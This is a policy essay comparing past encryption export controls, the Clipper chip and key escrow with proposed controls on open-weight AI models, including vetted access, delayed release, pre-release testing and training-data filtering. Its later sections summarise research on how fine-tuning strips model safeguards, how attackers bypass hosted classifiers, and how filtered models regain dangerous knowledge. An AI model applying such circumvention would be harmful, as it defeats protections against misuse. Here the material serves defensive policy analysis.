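McCullagh (1998) reports in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* that requiring key escrow, under which someone holds copies of keys for the state, would have raised the upper figure to $140 billion. The extra $44 billion comes to almost $9 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that escrow would cost consumers between $200 million and $2 billion a year.

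Lost sales also overstate the loss to the country. Elwell (2000), an economist at the Congressional Research Service, points out in *Export Controls* that when an export sale is lost, the workers and equipment behind it make something else, though less profitably. From studies of other trade barriers, he guessed that the national loss would be 5 to 35 per cent of the lost exports. Applied to the Business Software Alliance's $6–9 billion, this would give between $300 million and about $3 billion. He expected that the bills then before Congress to relax the encryption controls would benefit the economy as a whole only modestly.

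In hindsight none of these figures looks very reliable. The government lifted most of the controls less than two years into the Economic Strategy Institute's five-year forecast period, so the forecast never had a proper test. American companies kept their lead in software and did not suffer the large losses of market share that the industry feared, perhaps because the controls ended in time. But the trade associations mostly estimated lost revenue, which was probably the less important part of the cost. Kehl and colleagues list online banking, electronic medical records and online tax filing among the services that came to depend on strong encryption. Liberalisation does not account for all of their value, since banks already had an exemption and some services would have developed anyway. Still, a forecaster in 1993 could hardly have included services that did not yet exist.

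The estimates also left out a harm that came to light only in 2015. The terms agreed in 1992 limited the keys that scrambled messages to 40 bits, and the public keys that programs used to set up a secure connection to 512 bits. (Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary ones to give the same protection.) Programmers built these export-grade options into the software of the early web, and many never took them out. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker in the middle of a connection make a modern browser and website fall back on export-grade keys, which were by then easy to break. Large numbers of websites were vulnerable fifteen years after the government had abandoned the limit, and the people at risk included Americans, whom the export rules had never been meant to affect.

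### How far the comparison holds

In some respects the lesson is stronger for open weights. A software company could sell a strong version at home and a weak one abroad, though this was expensive. People in any country can download open weights, so requiring an export licence for them would tend to end publication at home too. Restrictions on weights would also face civilian demand from the start. Diffie and Landau judge that the controls on cryptography succeeded for forty of their fifty years, and for much of that time there was little civilian demand. General-purpose models already have many civilian users, so a government that restricts their weights now starts in a position more like that of 1996, when civilian demand for cryptography had grown, than that of 1950.

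Large software companies complied with the encryption rules of the 1990s, so the rules also restricted their ordinary customers. Alan Davidson, a lawyer at a civil liberties group, complained to Congress that criminals and hostile governments could get the strongest encryption while law-abiding people had only the weak encryption in mass-market products. A ban on hosting open-weight models would probably restrict law-abiding users in the same way.

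Reproducing a frontier model is much harder than reproducing a cipher. The Cato Institute's *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* pointed out in 1998 that Americans had no monopoly on the mathematics and that researchers elsewhere had designed strong ciphers of their own. A competent programmer could write one from a published description. A frontier model also needs a large cluster of chips, so a state that blocks publication of the weights may delay their spread for longer than it could delay a cipher's. This advantage shrinks if a foreign developer publishes a comparable model, as Chinese companies have been doing. It disappears once the weights are public, because anyone can then copy them perfectly at almost no cost, as with the encryption software that worried the National Research Council.

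Open-weight models have better substitutes than strong encryption had. A company that could not get a strong cipher had to use a weak one, which endangered everyone who exchanged confidential messages with the company. A company that loses access to an open-weight model can often use a closed one, usually without leaving its business partners worse off, so the value lost per user should generally be lower than it was for encryption.

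Language models may also allow better compromises than ciphers did. Any improvement that made a cipher more useful to a bank made it more useful to a spy, so a limit on strength hurt both. A language model has many separate abilities, and removing what it knows about dangerous viruses need not make it worse at translation. If developers can do this reliably in weights that anyone may modify, it would be a much better compromise than the 40-bit limit. Numerical limits would still go out of date. Faster computers made 40-bit keys too weak for the people who were allowed to use them. A fixed limit on computation would instead let through increasingly capable models, because better training methods allow developers to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

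The precedent is weakest on the kind of harm involved. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, and the state lost the ability to listen. In a classified 1992 report, quoted in *A Milestone in Encryption Control What Sank the US Key Escrow Policy*, the FBI warned that unregulated cryptography would create an "electronic sanctuary" for crime. The loss was real, but a criminal with perfect encryption still had to find the means to commit the crime, and the police could still use informants, searches and records of who had contacted whom. A capable model can supply some of those means, by finding a way into a network or helping to design a toxin. Models also help defenders, as encryption did, so the net effect is uncertain. But the worst outcome is far worse than a call the police can't intercept, and a government could reasonably accept the risk it took with cryptography in 2000 but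 refuse the risk of a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

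## Exemptions for widely available products

American companies can export most consumer encryption without a licence under the mass-market exemption, which lifts most controls from products sold widely to the general public. If a company builds the same cipher, with the same key length, into equipment for a telephone network, officials want to review it first. The exemption comes closer than anything else in export law to the argument from breadth, since officials have to consider how wide a range of people might want the product. A government that decided to control open weights could adopt a similar exemption fairly easily, although it would suit them poorly in some respects.

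### From key length to sales channel

Exemptions for widely available products predate the American reversal of 2000. In 1991 COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War, decided to exempt mass-market software from controls, including encryption software. Most members followed the decision, but the United States kept stricter rules for encryption. Its main concession for ordinary programs was the 40-bit limit.

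COCOM dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is a looser group of states that agree on a list of goods to control and enforce it through their own laws. The list at first kept the 1991 exemption, but in December 1998 the members removed encryption from that exemption and added a separate Cryptography Note, which exempted mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. This was more restrictive for countries that had been exempting such software regardless of its strength.

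The Bureau of Export Administration (later the Bureau of Industry and Security) brought the note into American law with *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits needed no licence once officials had reviewed them. The rule also contained the concession for retail products with longer keys. To decide what was retail, officials looked at a product's functions, sales volume and distribution, whether customers could modify it, and how much support it needed from the supplier, not counting help-desk calls.

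In December 2000 the Wassenaar members dropped the 64-bit ceiling, and the United States followed eighteen months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) let companies export mass-market products with keys of any length to most countries without a licence after a thirty-day review. Companies did not have to report their sales, and they could ship to customers in the European Union and eight other countries before the review finished. The Bureau expected the change to help American companies compete and to promote secure electronic commerce, privacy and the protection of critical infrastructure.

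Since then, even the review has mostly ended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) let companies classify most mass-market products themselves, provided they registered and sent in a list every year. The Bureau later dropped the registration requirement, and in 2021 it stopped requiring companies to put most mass-market products on the list. *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements* calls the 2021 change fairly significant. The main encryption entry still covers ordinary ciphers only if their keys are longer than 56 bits, so products with shorter keys don't need the exemption.

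### What counts as mass market

In American law the Cryptography Note is Note 3 to Category 5, Part 2 of the control list. Other governments copy it into their own lists almost word for word. In the version that the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Part 2—“Information Security”* gives, as revised in July 2025, a product has to meet all of these conditions:

1. The public can buy it without restriction, from stock, at retail selling points, whether over the counter, by post, online or by telephone.
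2. The user cannot easily change its cryptographic functions.
3. The user can install it without substantial further support from the supplier.
4. The supplier will give the authorities details on request, so that they can check the other conditions.

Between the last two, the Hong Kong text has an item that used to contain the 64-bit ceiling and now contains only the word "Deleted".

An explanatory note adds that the product must be "of potential interest to a wide range of individuals and businesses", and that buyers must be able to find out its price and main functions without consulting the supplier. Authorities may also consider the quantity sold, the skill needed to use the product, its typical customers and uses, and whether the supplier turns some buyers away. A separate paragraph covers components of mass-market products whose main function is not security and that add no new encryption.

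The phrase about a wide range of individuals and businesses is close to a legal test of breadth, although it concerns the variety of customers more than the variety of purposes. A program with one purpose can pass if enough different people share that purpose. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Mass market (Section 740.17)*, even a product sold only to businesses can qualify. None of the conditions concerns harm, which American officials deal with separately through a list of products that cannot have the exemption.

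### The present procedure

Strong encryption equipment starts in entry 5A002, and strong encryption software in 5D002. Exporting items in these entries to any country except Canada requires a licence unless an exception applies. A product that meets the Cryptography Note moves to 5A992.c or 5D992.c, where only anti-terrorism controls remain, and can go to most places without a licence. The United States added these two lighter classes, since the Wassenaar list does not cover mass-market encryption.

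The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out License Exception ENC, under which companies can usually export products that don't meet the note's criteria. It also contains the procedure for mass-market products. A company can classify ordinary products of either kind itself and export them at once. It must still report most products outside the mass market once a year. The current regulation requires no such report for finished mass-market products, although the Bureau's guidance page still mentions one. Companies that use proprietary or unpublished ciphers, or that sell chips or programmers' toolkits outside the mass market, must send the Bureau a classification request and wait thirty days before exporting.

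Some products cannot qualify as mass-market items, however many a company sells. They include high-capacity network equipment, tools for breaking into networks or breaking ciphers, digital forensics equipment, radios for the emergency services and products customised for governments. Exporters can still supply most of them to private customers under a licence exception if they submit a classification request first and report sales twice a year, but they may need a licence to supply a government. The exception also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use an intrusion tool on a system without its owner's permission. A seller who deals with each buyer can be expected to notice signs of such use.

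License Exception ENC does not cover exports to the embargoed countries in the Bureau's groups E:1 and E:2, such as Iran and Cuba, or the release of encryption source code to nationals of those countries. Anti-terrorism controls also restrict sales of mass-market products to embargoed countries.

Published source code gets the most generous exemption. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items*, encryption source code that anyone can obtain falls outside the export regulations, even if its owner charges companies a royalty for building products on it. The developer has to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* reduces the law to two questions for open-source projects, which are whether the code is public and whether it either follows a public standard or the developer has sent the notice.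 The compiled program is also exempt if its source code is. Published encryption software stays controlled only if it fails these conditions.

### Three products

Suppose a company sells a messaging app that encrypts conversations with a standard cipher and 256-bit keys. The app initially falls under 5D002 because it is communications software that uses keys longer than 56 bits. But anyone can get it from an app store and install it without help, users cannot alter the encryption, and it could appeal to a wide range of people. It also has none of the excluded functions, so the company can classify it as 5D992.c and start selling it abroad the same day.

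The company gains more if the app is free. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* uses a free smartphone app as an example of software that is no longer subject to the export regulations once its developer has classified it. The paid version would remain subject to them, including the limits on exports to embargoed countries. Separate sanctions laws may still apply to both.

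A cryptographic library is a collection of ready-made encryption routines that programmers build into other software. A library that a company sells to software firms is probably not a mass-market product, since its customers are specialists. *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security expected most libraries to fail the mass-market test. The company's library therefore stays in 5D002, and the company submits a classification request and waits thirty days before selling it to most of the world. If volunteers post online the source code of an equivalent library that uses standard ciphers, the regulations do not apply to it. The Bureau's *Encryption FAQs* (2017) explain that developers have to classify their own product separately from the encryption inside it, so the messaging app could contain either library without inheriting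 its status.

The third product is a gateway that encrypts ten gigabits of traffic a second on a telephone carrier's long-distance lines. The limit for such network equipment with keys over 80 bits is 250 megabits a second, so the gateway stays in 5A002. Thirty days after submitting a classification request, the manufacturer can sell it to private carriers and less sensitive government bodies in most countries. The manufacturer needs a licence to sell it to more sensitive government bodies outside a list of friendly states. The gateway may use the same cipher as the app, but officials treat the two products differently because of how much traffic the gateway carries and who buys it.

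### Two reasons for an exemption

Wide sale can justify an exemption because it shows that many people have a legitimate use for the product, so a restriction would take away a lot of value. It can also justify one because the product is already beyond control, so a restriction would achieve little. In the rule that compares the harm prevented (eH) with the value lost (cB), the first argument is that cB is large, and the second is that e is small.

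American officials have used both arguments. The requirement that a product interest a wide range of people concerns legitimate use, as do the benefits to commerce and privacy that the Bureau expected in 2002. The Bureau later exempted mass-market programs once their developers had published them, and gave futility as the reason. Visual Compliance's *Publicly available mass market encryption software* reproduces the Bureau's reasoning that no regulation prevented developers from publishing such software and that any user could download it afterwards.

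The two reasons for exempting a product, that controls would be futile and that its uses are worth protecting, usually both applied to encryption, so officials had little need to distinguish them. But one can apply without the other. Copies of DeepNude, an application for undressing people in photographs, kept circulating after its creator withdrew it. Futility would count in favour of exempting it from export controls, though it had no use worth protecting. A new program that nobody has yet sold may be useful, but controlling it would not be futile because a government could still stop it.

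General-purpose weights have a good claim to exemption on the ground of legitimate use, and download figures partly support it. Özcan and colleagues report that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose ones less than a year old, so there is evidently demand for them. But download figures don't show what people do with a model, or whether a hospital or a criminal downloaded it.

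The futility argument is strong against a rule meant to stop people from obtaining weights that are already public. It is weaker against a hosting rule, because many users of the largest models depend on rented computers. It also doesn't apply to the next frontier model, because having last year's weights does not give anyone that model. The argument therefore supports exempting a model that is already public and others no more capable, but it is a poor reason to exempt open weights as a class.

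### The rule of January 2025

Entry 4E091 in the first American export rule for model weights applied only to unpublished weights, as Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) explains. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the entry could cover weights produced abroad in a data centre with controlled chips, and it included foreign-produced versions that someone had since fine-tuned or compressed.

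In its preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyber operations or mass surveillance. It also expected large benefits for healthcare, education and food supply, provided that approved organisations held the models under secure conditions. The Bureau nevertheless exempted weights that anyone could download, which its reasoning suggests should have worried it most. *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes its explanation that the benefits of publishing such weights currently outweighed the risks. This is the argument from legitimate use, and the word "currently" left the Bureau free to change its mind as open models improved.

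Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that the Bureau's rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training had passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This exemption fits the argument from futility, since restricting such weights would achieve little when an adversary could download better ones. Their marginal risk, meaning the harm their release would add beyond what existing tools and models already make possible, was low. The exemption would also expand to more closed models whenever someone published a stronger open one, and nothing in the firm's summary suggests that the publisher had to be American.

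*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exclusion for leaving most open-source development outside the controls. Oddly, an American developer with a closed model above the threshold would have needed a licence to send the weights to one hospital in Brazil, but not to post them online for anyone to download. Still, the Bureau had some reason to tolerate this, because few companies would give away a valuable model just to avoid applying for a licence.

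Two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was abandoning the rule, and the Bureau promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* concluded in 2026 that Washington had no legal tool for controlling weights. That conclusion fairly describes the position of published models, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, at least for closed models.

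The government continued to distinguish between closed and open models after the rule ended. In 2026 the White House drew up a framework for testing models' cyber capabilities before release. Tech Brew reported that the framework covered only closed models judged to be state of the art, a limit the White House had not explained.

### A mass-market rule for weights

Published weights are already outside the export regulations, so a mass-market exemption would matter only if lawmakers first brought them in. Encryption also offers a precedent for doing that. The Bureau controls encryption software because it can encrypt, regardless of any information it conveys, and lawmakers could likewise control weights because of what a model can do. The exemption would then leave most models as free from control as they are now. Here is how an open-weight model would fare under the exemption's existing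 conditions, with safeguards in place of cryptographic functions.

| Condition in the Cryptography Note | A typical open-weight model |
|---|---|
| The public can get it without restriction | Passes, if a free download counts as a sale |
| The user cannot easily change the protected functions | Fails, because users can remove safeguards |
| The user can install it without much support | Passes if small; doubtful if it needs a rack of chips |
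| A wide range of people and businesses may want it | Passes |
| Buyers can learn its price and main functions beforehand | Passes, though some abilities may be unknown even to the developer |
| The supplier can give the authorities details | Passes |

This failure is serious because officials could release a consumer encryption product knowing that it would stay roughly as they had classified it. They cannot assume this about a model that anyone can fine-tune. A literal copy of the Cryptography Note would therefore exempt a closed chatbot but not any open-weight model. Lawmakers who wanted to help open models would have to drop the condition that users cannot easily change the product, and judge a model by what it could do with its safeguards removed. Published encryption source code is a closer precedent because anyone can rewrite it too.

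An exemption based on wide availability would also reward developers for publishing weights first, because once enough people had downloaded them, the developer could cite the number of downloads as proof that the exemption applied. Giving a model away would be expensive for a company that earns its money by selling access to it, but less so for one that earns its money from chips or cloud computing.

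The encryption rules avoid part of this problem by keeping free mass-market software under the regulations until its developer has met the classification requirements, so publishing the software does not by itself exempt it. A rule for weights could likewise require classification before release, with test results attached. This step has become a formality for most encryption, but weights would need a real examination because nobody can recall them if the classification turns out to be wrong.

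Wide availability also doesn't show that a model is safe. A model that fifty million people use to translate letters might still be the first that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The encryption rules suggest a remedy, because they deny the exemption to intrusion tools and codebreaking equipment, however popular these become. A rule for weights could likewise exempt general-purpose models by default but exclude any that could, for instance, break into well-defended networks unaided or give substantial help with a biological weapon.

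Excluding dangerous products from the exemption would be harder for AI models than it was for encryption. An intrusion tool is a separate product, so excluding it doesn't affect people who buy office software. A general-purpose model that can attack a network can also translate and do bookkeeping, and excluding the model takes away all of these uses. The most useful models would probably be the most likely to be excluded, because finding flaws in software is part of writing it well. If many of them were excluded, the exemption would mainly protect weaker models, which need it least.

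The limit on network equipment may be a better guide. A home router and a carrier's gateway do similar work, and officials separated them with a threshold in megabits per second. An exclusion for models could depend on how much a model adds to what people can already do, so that a little knowledge of chemistry would not disqualify it. This would be harder to measure than network traffic, however, because evaluators can overlook a dangerous ability or fail to draw it out. The parts of the encryption rules that depend on the customer, such as licences for sensitive government bodies, would not work for a file that anyone can download.

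Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens when someone modifies an exempt model. Under the encryption rules, a company that builds on another's encryption has to classify its own product. If the same applied to weights, a startup that fine-tuned a model to read builders' invoices would have to classify the result before sending it abroad. That might take an afternoon, but if the law required a full safety test instead, the test could cost more than the fine-tuning did. A criminal who had removed the safeguards from the same model would not comply with either requirement.

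## Key escrow and other compromises

A compromise changes a product, or the terms on which people get it, so that most legitimate users can still use it while the state keeps some control. It differs from an exemption, which frees some products from a rule without changing them. In the decision rule, a compromise should reduce the share of legitimate value lost (c) by more than it reduces the share of harm prevented (e).

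Four questions help in judging these schemes: which legitimate uses survive, whom people have to trust, whether they can avoid the scheme by using a foreign product, and whether they have a reason to adopt it. The American government's best-known compromise on encryption did poorly on nearly all of them.

### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the White House (1993) announced the Clipper chip, a microchip for telephones that would encrypt calls but let police with legal authority listen to them. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the computer scientist Matt Blaze (2011) describes the policy as a stick and a carrot. The munitions rules deterred companies from putting strong encryption into consumer products, but the government offered an exception for products that gave it a way in.

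The government got access through key escrow. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government stored a copy in two parts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, held one part and the Treasury Department held the other, so neither could eavesdrop on its own.

The chip encrypted each call with a temporary key. At the start of the call, it also transmitted a copy of that key, encrypted so that the government could recover it, as Blaze explains. Police who had recorded a call would take their wiretap authorisation to the two agencies, and each would release its part of the chip's key. The complete key decrypted the temporary one, which decrypted the conversation. *The Clipper Chip* (Denning, 1993) describes the chip as tamper-proof, which it had to be because the scheme would fail if users could disable the part that gave police access.

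In return, users would get a much stronger cipher than the ones on sale. A panel of outside experts led by Dorothy Denning estimated that 36 years would pass before finding a key by trial and error cost as little as it then did for DES, the older standard. The White House (1994) stressed that use of the chip was voluntary and promised to allow exports of products that contained it. The government also hoped to create a market by buying the devices itself, and *Presidential Decision Directives* records a plan for the Attorney General to buy several thousand.

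Few people wanted the Clipper chip. According to Kehl and colleagues, two of the 320 replies to NIST's request for comments were favourable, and a March 1994 poll found that 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip. People did not trust the government to hold the keys, and the cipher was secret, so independent experts could not examine it freely. Twenty-six large computer companies, including Apple and IBM, doubted that the plan made economic sense. The chips were expensive and came from a single supplier. AT&T put them into a secure telephone, but few customers outside the government bought one.

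Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a phone when two American agencies held its keys, because encryption without escrow was available elsewhere. Criminals could get it too, and Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal or terrorist organisation would choose the one code the government had the keys to.

In 1994 Blaze showed that a user could keep the chip's encryption while evading the government's access. Kehl and colleagues call this the final blow. *A history of backdoors* (2015) quotes a different view from Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's chief lawyer. He pointed out that the trick took considerable effort and that Blaze's paper did not question the security the chip gave its users. Baker was right about the users, but the flaw threatened the government's access, which was all the government gained from the arrangement. It is uncertain how much the flaw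 contributed to the chip's failure. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four other explanations for the end of the escrow policy as a whole, including legal challenges and the industry's fear of losing business abroad, and finds that historians have done little to establish how much each mattered.

The chip also suited only a few uses of encryption. Its cipher was secret, so it could exist only inside hardware made with the government. This was tolerable for a telephone but useless for an office program or a web browser, and by 1994 encryption was spreading mainly through software.

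### Key recovery

The government's next proposals dealt with software, and *It Came From Planet Clipper*, a legal history, treats them as a separate phase of the policy. Certified third parties would hold the keys instead of two federal agencies, and companies that cooperated could export stronger products. Officials increasingly called this "key recovery", which sounded more like a service to the customer.

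Key escrow could be useful to customers for stored files. If a company's accountant died with the only password to the accounts, for example, the company could open them with a spare key. But hardly anybody needs a spare key to a telephone call, because if the encryption fails the callers can ring again. The police wanted quick access to calls and messages as well as files, without the user's knowledge, and no customer had a commercial reason to pay for that.

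Eleven cryptographers and security specialists, including Blaze and Whitfield Diffie, set out the technical objections in 1997 in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. A store of keys would attract thieves, since a single theft could expose huge numbers of people. A national system would have to connect thousands of products, key holders and police forces, and nobody knew how to build such a complex system securely. It would also prevent people from destroying each key after a conversation, a useful precaution that ensures a later theft reveals nothing.

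The same eleven people and four others repeated the warning in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), after the FBI's director had asked for a way into encrypted phones. By then far more of the economy depended on encryption, so a flaw in the access system would do more damage. They also asked which governments would get access, since an American company that built a way in for the FBI would find it hard to refuse one to China.

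The many uses of encryption made key recovery less popular. They also made it more dangerous, because a thief who broke into the place where the keys were stored could gain more.

### A weaker signal for civilians

The state can also keep the best version of a technology and give the public a weaker one. The Global Positioning System (GPS) lets a receiver calculate its position from satellite signals. The US Defense Department built it for the armed forces and let civilians use it for free, but during the 1990s it added errors to the civilian signal, so a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. Military receivers had keys that removed the error, so an enemy with a shop-bought receiver could not aim as precisely as the American forces.

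This compromise lasted about ten years. Civilians did not have to hand over any secrets, and an error of 100 metres was tolerable for a hiker or a ship in open water. Weakening did more damage to the 40-bit export ciphers, because a cipher that an eavesdropper can break is hardly worth having, while a rough position is still useful.

The degraded signal became harder to justify as people found more uses for GPS. Drivers wanted to know which street they were on, and airlines hoped to use GPS for landing. Engineers had also found that a station at a known location could measure the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran a network of such stations, so one part of the government was removing errors that another had added.

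President Clinton ended the degradation of civilian GPS signals in May 2000, and civilian receivers became up to ten times more accurate overnight. By then the armed forces had shown that they could deny GPS signals to an enemy within a particular region. Regional denial separated hostile uses from civilian ones much better than reducing accuracy slightly for everyone.

### Compromises for model weights

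Key escrow has no close counterpart for open weights, because a downloaded model sends no messages for the state to unlock. A compromise has to keep the weights on a company's server, delay their release, test the model before release, or change what the model learns. Developers can change what it learns through data filtering, which removes dangerous material before training, or modular training, which confines that material to a part of the model they can delete.

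| Scheme | Legitimate uses that survive | Whom people must trust | Do foreign substitutes defeat it? | Reason to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access with safeguards | Most, but not offline work or study of the weights | The company | Yes, once an open model is nearly as good | No need to buy hardware |
| Vetted access | Those of approved users | The company and whoever does the vetting | Same | Early use of the strongest models |
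| Delayed release | Nearly all, but later | Developers and evaluators | Partly, since some users will not wait | A free model that was recently among the best |
| Testing before release | All, if the model passes | The evaluators | Yes, if foreign developers skip the tests | Evidence of safety; little for developers unless the law requires it |
| Data filtering | All but specialist work on the filtered subject | The developer who chooses what to remove | For criminals, if a similar unfiltered model exists | Most users lose nothing they would notice |
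| Modular training | Same as filtering, plus hosted specialist work | The developer and whoever does the vetting | Same as filtering | Same, and cheaper than training several models |

### Hosted and vetted access

The company that hosts a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and can screen each request with a classifier, a smaller model that looks for signs of misuse. Fortune (2026) notes that neither safeguard holds for open weights. They are not reliable on hosted models either, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that attackers have found easy ways past hosted classifiers. But the hosting company can at least notice an attack and close the attacker's account.

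Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model with their own data. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that this captures most of the benefits of openness, but the company has a commercial interest in that view because it sells such a service. Hosted fine-tuning would suit the startup that wants a model to read builders' invoices, but not the hospital or the university researchers.

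Under vetted access, a company gives the strongest capabilities only to people it has checked. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. It gave the model to a small group of trusted organisations first so they could prepare their defences. Thinking Machines proposes similar arrangements for vetted defenders who need to fine-tune a model and for researchers who need to look inside one.

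Vetting users works well when the people with a legitimate use are few and easy to identify. A general-purpose model has too many legitimate users for anyone to check them all, and a company in a hurry will probably approve a famous bank before a small clinic. Vetting is therefore better suited to controlling access to a few dangerous capabilities than to whole models.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers might one day give the weights themselves to verified users for approved purposes, as hospitals and universities do with restricted medical databases. This would restore offline use and private fine-tuning, but a single dishonest or careless recipient could put them online.

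Thinking Machines would combine these arrangements into stages, starting with access for a limited group and then widening it to the public, with monitoring. It would publish the weights last, and only if evidence from the earlier stages supported doing so. The company admits it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify each step. It also has limited time. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A careful sequence of stages could easily take longer than that, and defenders would then lose their head start.

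### Older models on a schedule

Publishing a model late resembles the GPS compromise, since the public gets a weaker version than the best one available. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), three researchers at the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposed a bargain that could work this way. AI companies had asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let competitors cooperate against security threats without fear of prosecution or lawsuits. The proposal would grant it only to companies that agreed to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

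The leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models, according to the proposal. One reason is that they fear distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a more advanced one. Other American developers do publish weights, but irregularly, so businesses cannot plan around the next release and many start with a Chinese model. A release schedule would give these businesses a domestic alternative. Nearly all the legitimate uses would survive, including those of the hospital and the researchers.

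Choosing the length of the delay is difficult. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, an American company that waited a year would often be publishing a model no better than those anyone could already download. The release would add little risk, and little benefit except to users who prefer an American supplier. A release after two months would be much more useful to both legitimate users and criminals.

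The bargain also depends on the companies wanting the safe harbour. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that they already have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. If so, they might prefer to keep their older models and do without the safe harbour. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill that would ease antitrust worries about security work. If Congress passed such a bill without requiring releases, it would have granted the relief it could have offered in exchange for them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, object to the exemption itself, calling the request for it a ruse.

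*Position* (2025) proposes that frontier laboratories release small "analog" models, which would be another kind of weaker public model. These could help the university group study how models work, but not a startup that needs the large model's capabilities.

### Testing before release

Thinking Machines' testing of its own open-weight model, Inkling, gives an idea of what a thorough test involves. The company tested whether the model had dangerous knowledge and could apply it in realistic settings. It also gave four outside organisations early access to look for different kinds of harm. It then fine-tuned a version to comply with harmful requests, repeated the tests on that version, and concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company published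 the full model in July and held back the weights of a smaller one until it had finished testing.

Because this test measures marginal risk, each model that passes becomes part of the standard for the next. A long series of models could therefore pass even if each were slightly more dangerous than the one before. Özcan and colleagues criticize OpenAI's 2025 test of its open-weight model gpt-oss on similar grounds, saying it relied on a moving target. Within weeks of that release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. A developer that does no testing can thus raise the level of risk that other developers' tests accept.

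A fixed limit would avoid this but could become a ban. In July 2026 the newsletter Interconnects reported that Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, had asked for exemptions from a federal review programme. It expected the government to ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model much more capable than the best then available. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) also reports the criticism that such rules could protect the largest companies from competition.

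Testing has little effect on misuse if people can download an untested foreign equivalent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, but accepts that the tests would have to be global and that China would have to take part.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If a model never learns a dangerous subject, a user who removes its refusals gains much less. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They trained some on ordinary text and others on text without documents on biology relevant to weapons.

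The filter first flagged any document containing two or more terms from a list of about 6,000, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work. In the most successful version, the researchers removed all flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the total, from the main training data. For a shorter final phase of training, they used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The two-step filter needed less than 1 per cent as much computation as the training.

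The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions on harmless topics related to biological weapons. The filtered models did little better than guessing, though filtering hardly changed their scores on general tests. The filtered models also resisted tampering. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) from relevant scientific papers. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles, which undid an older safeguard, restored none of the missing knowledge.

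The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so the cost of computing would stop few people. Collecting the right documents is harder. EleutherAI hopes that filtering will work against attackers who lack those documents, but does not expect it to work against attackers with an unlimited supply.

Filtering also fails when the user provides the missing information. When given a summary of a paper that contained the answer, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. This is less worrying because someone who has already found the right paper needs the model less. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics, helped until the researchers removed it by fine-tuning. No combination of safeguards they tried withstood the two attacks used together.

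Later experiments improved on the method. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserves more of the useful text. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. After filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about a 30th. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also periodically trained the model to get worse at medical text. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost ability as an attacker needed after filtering alone.

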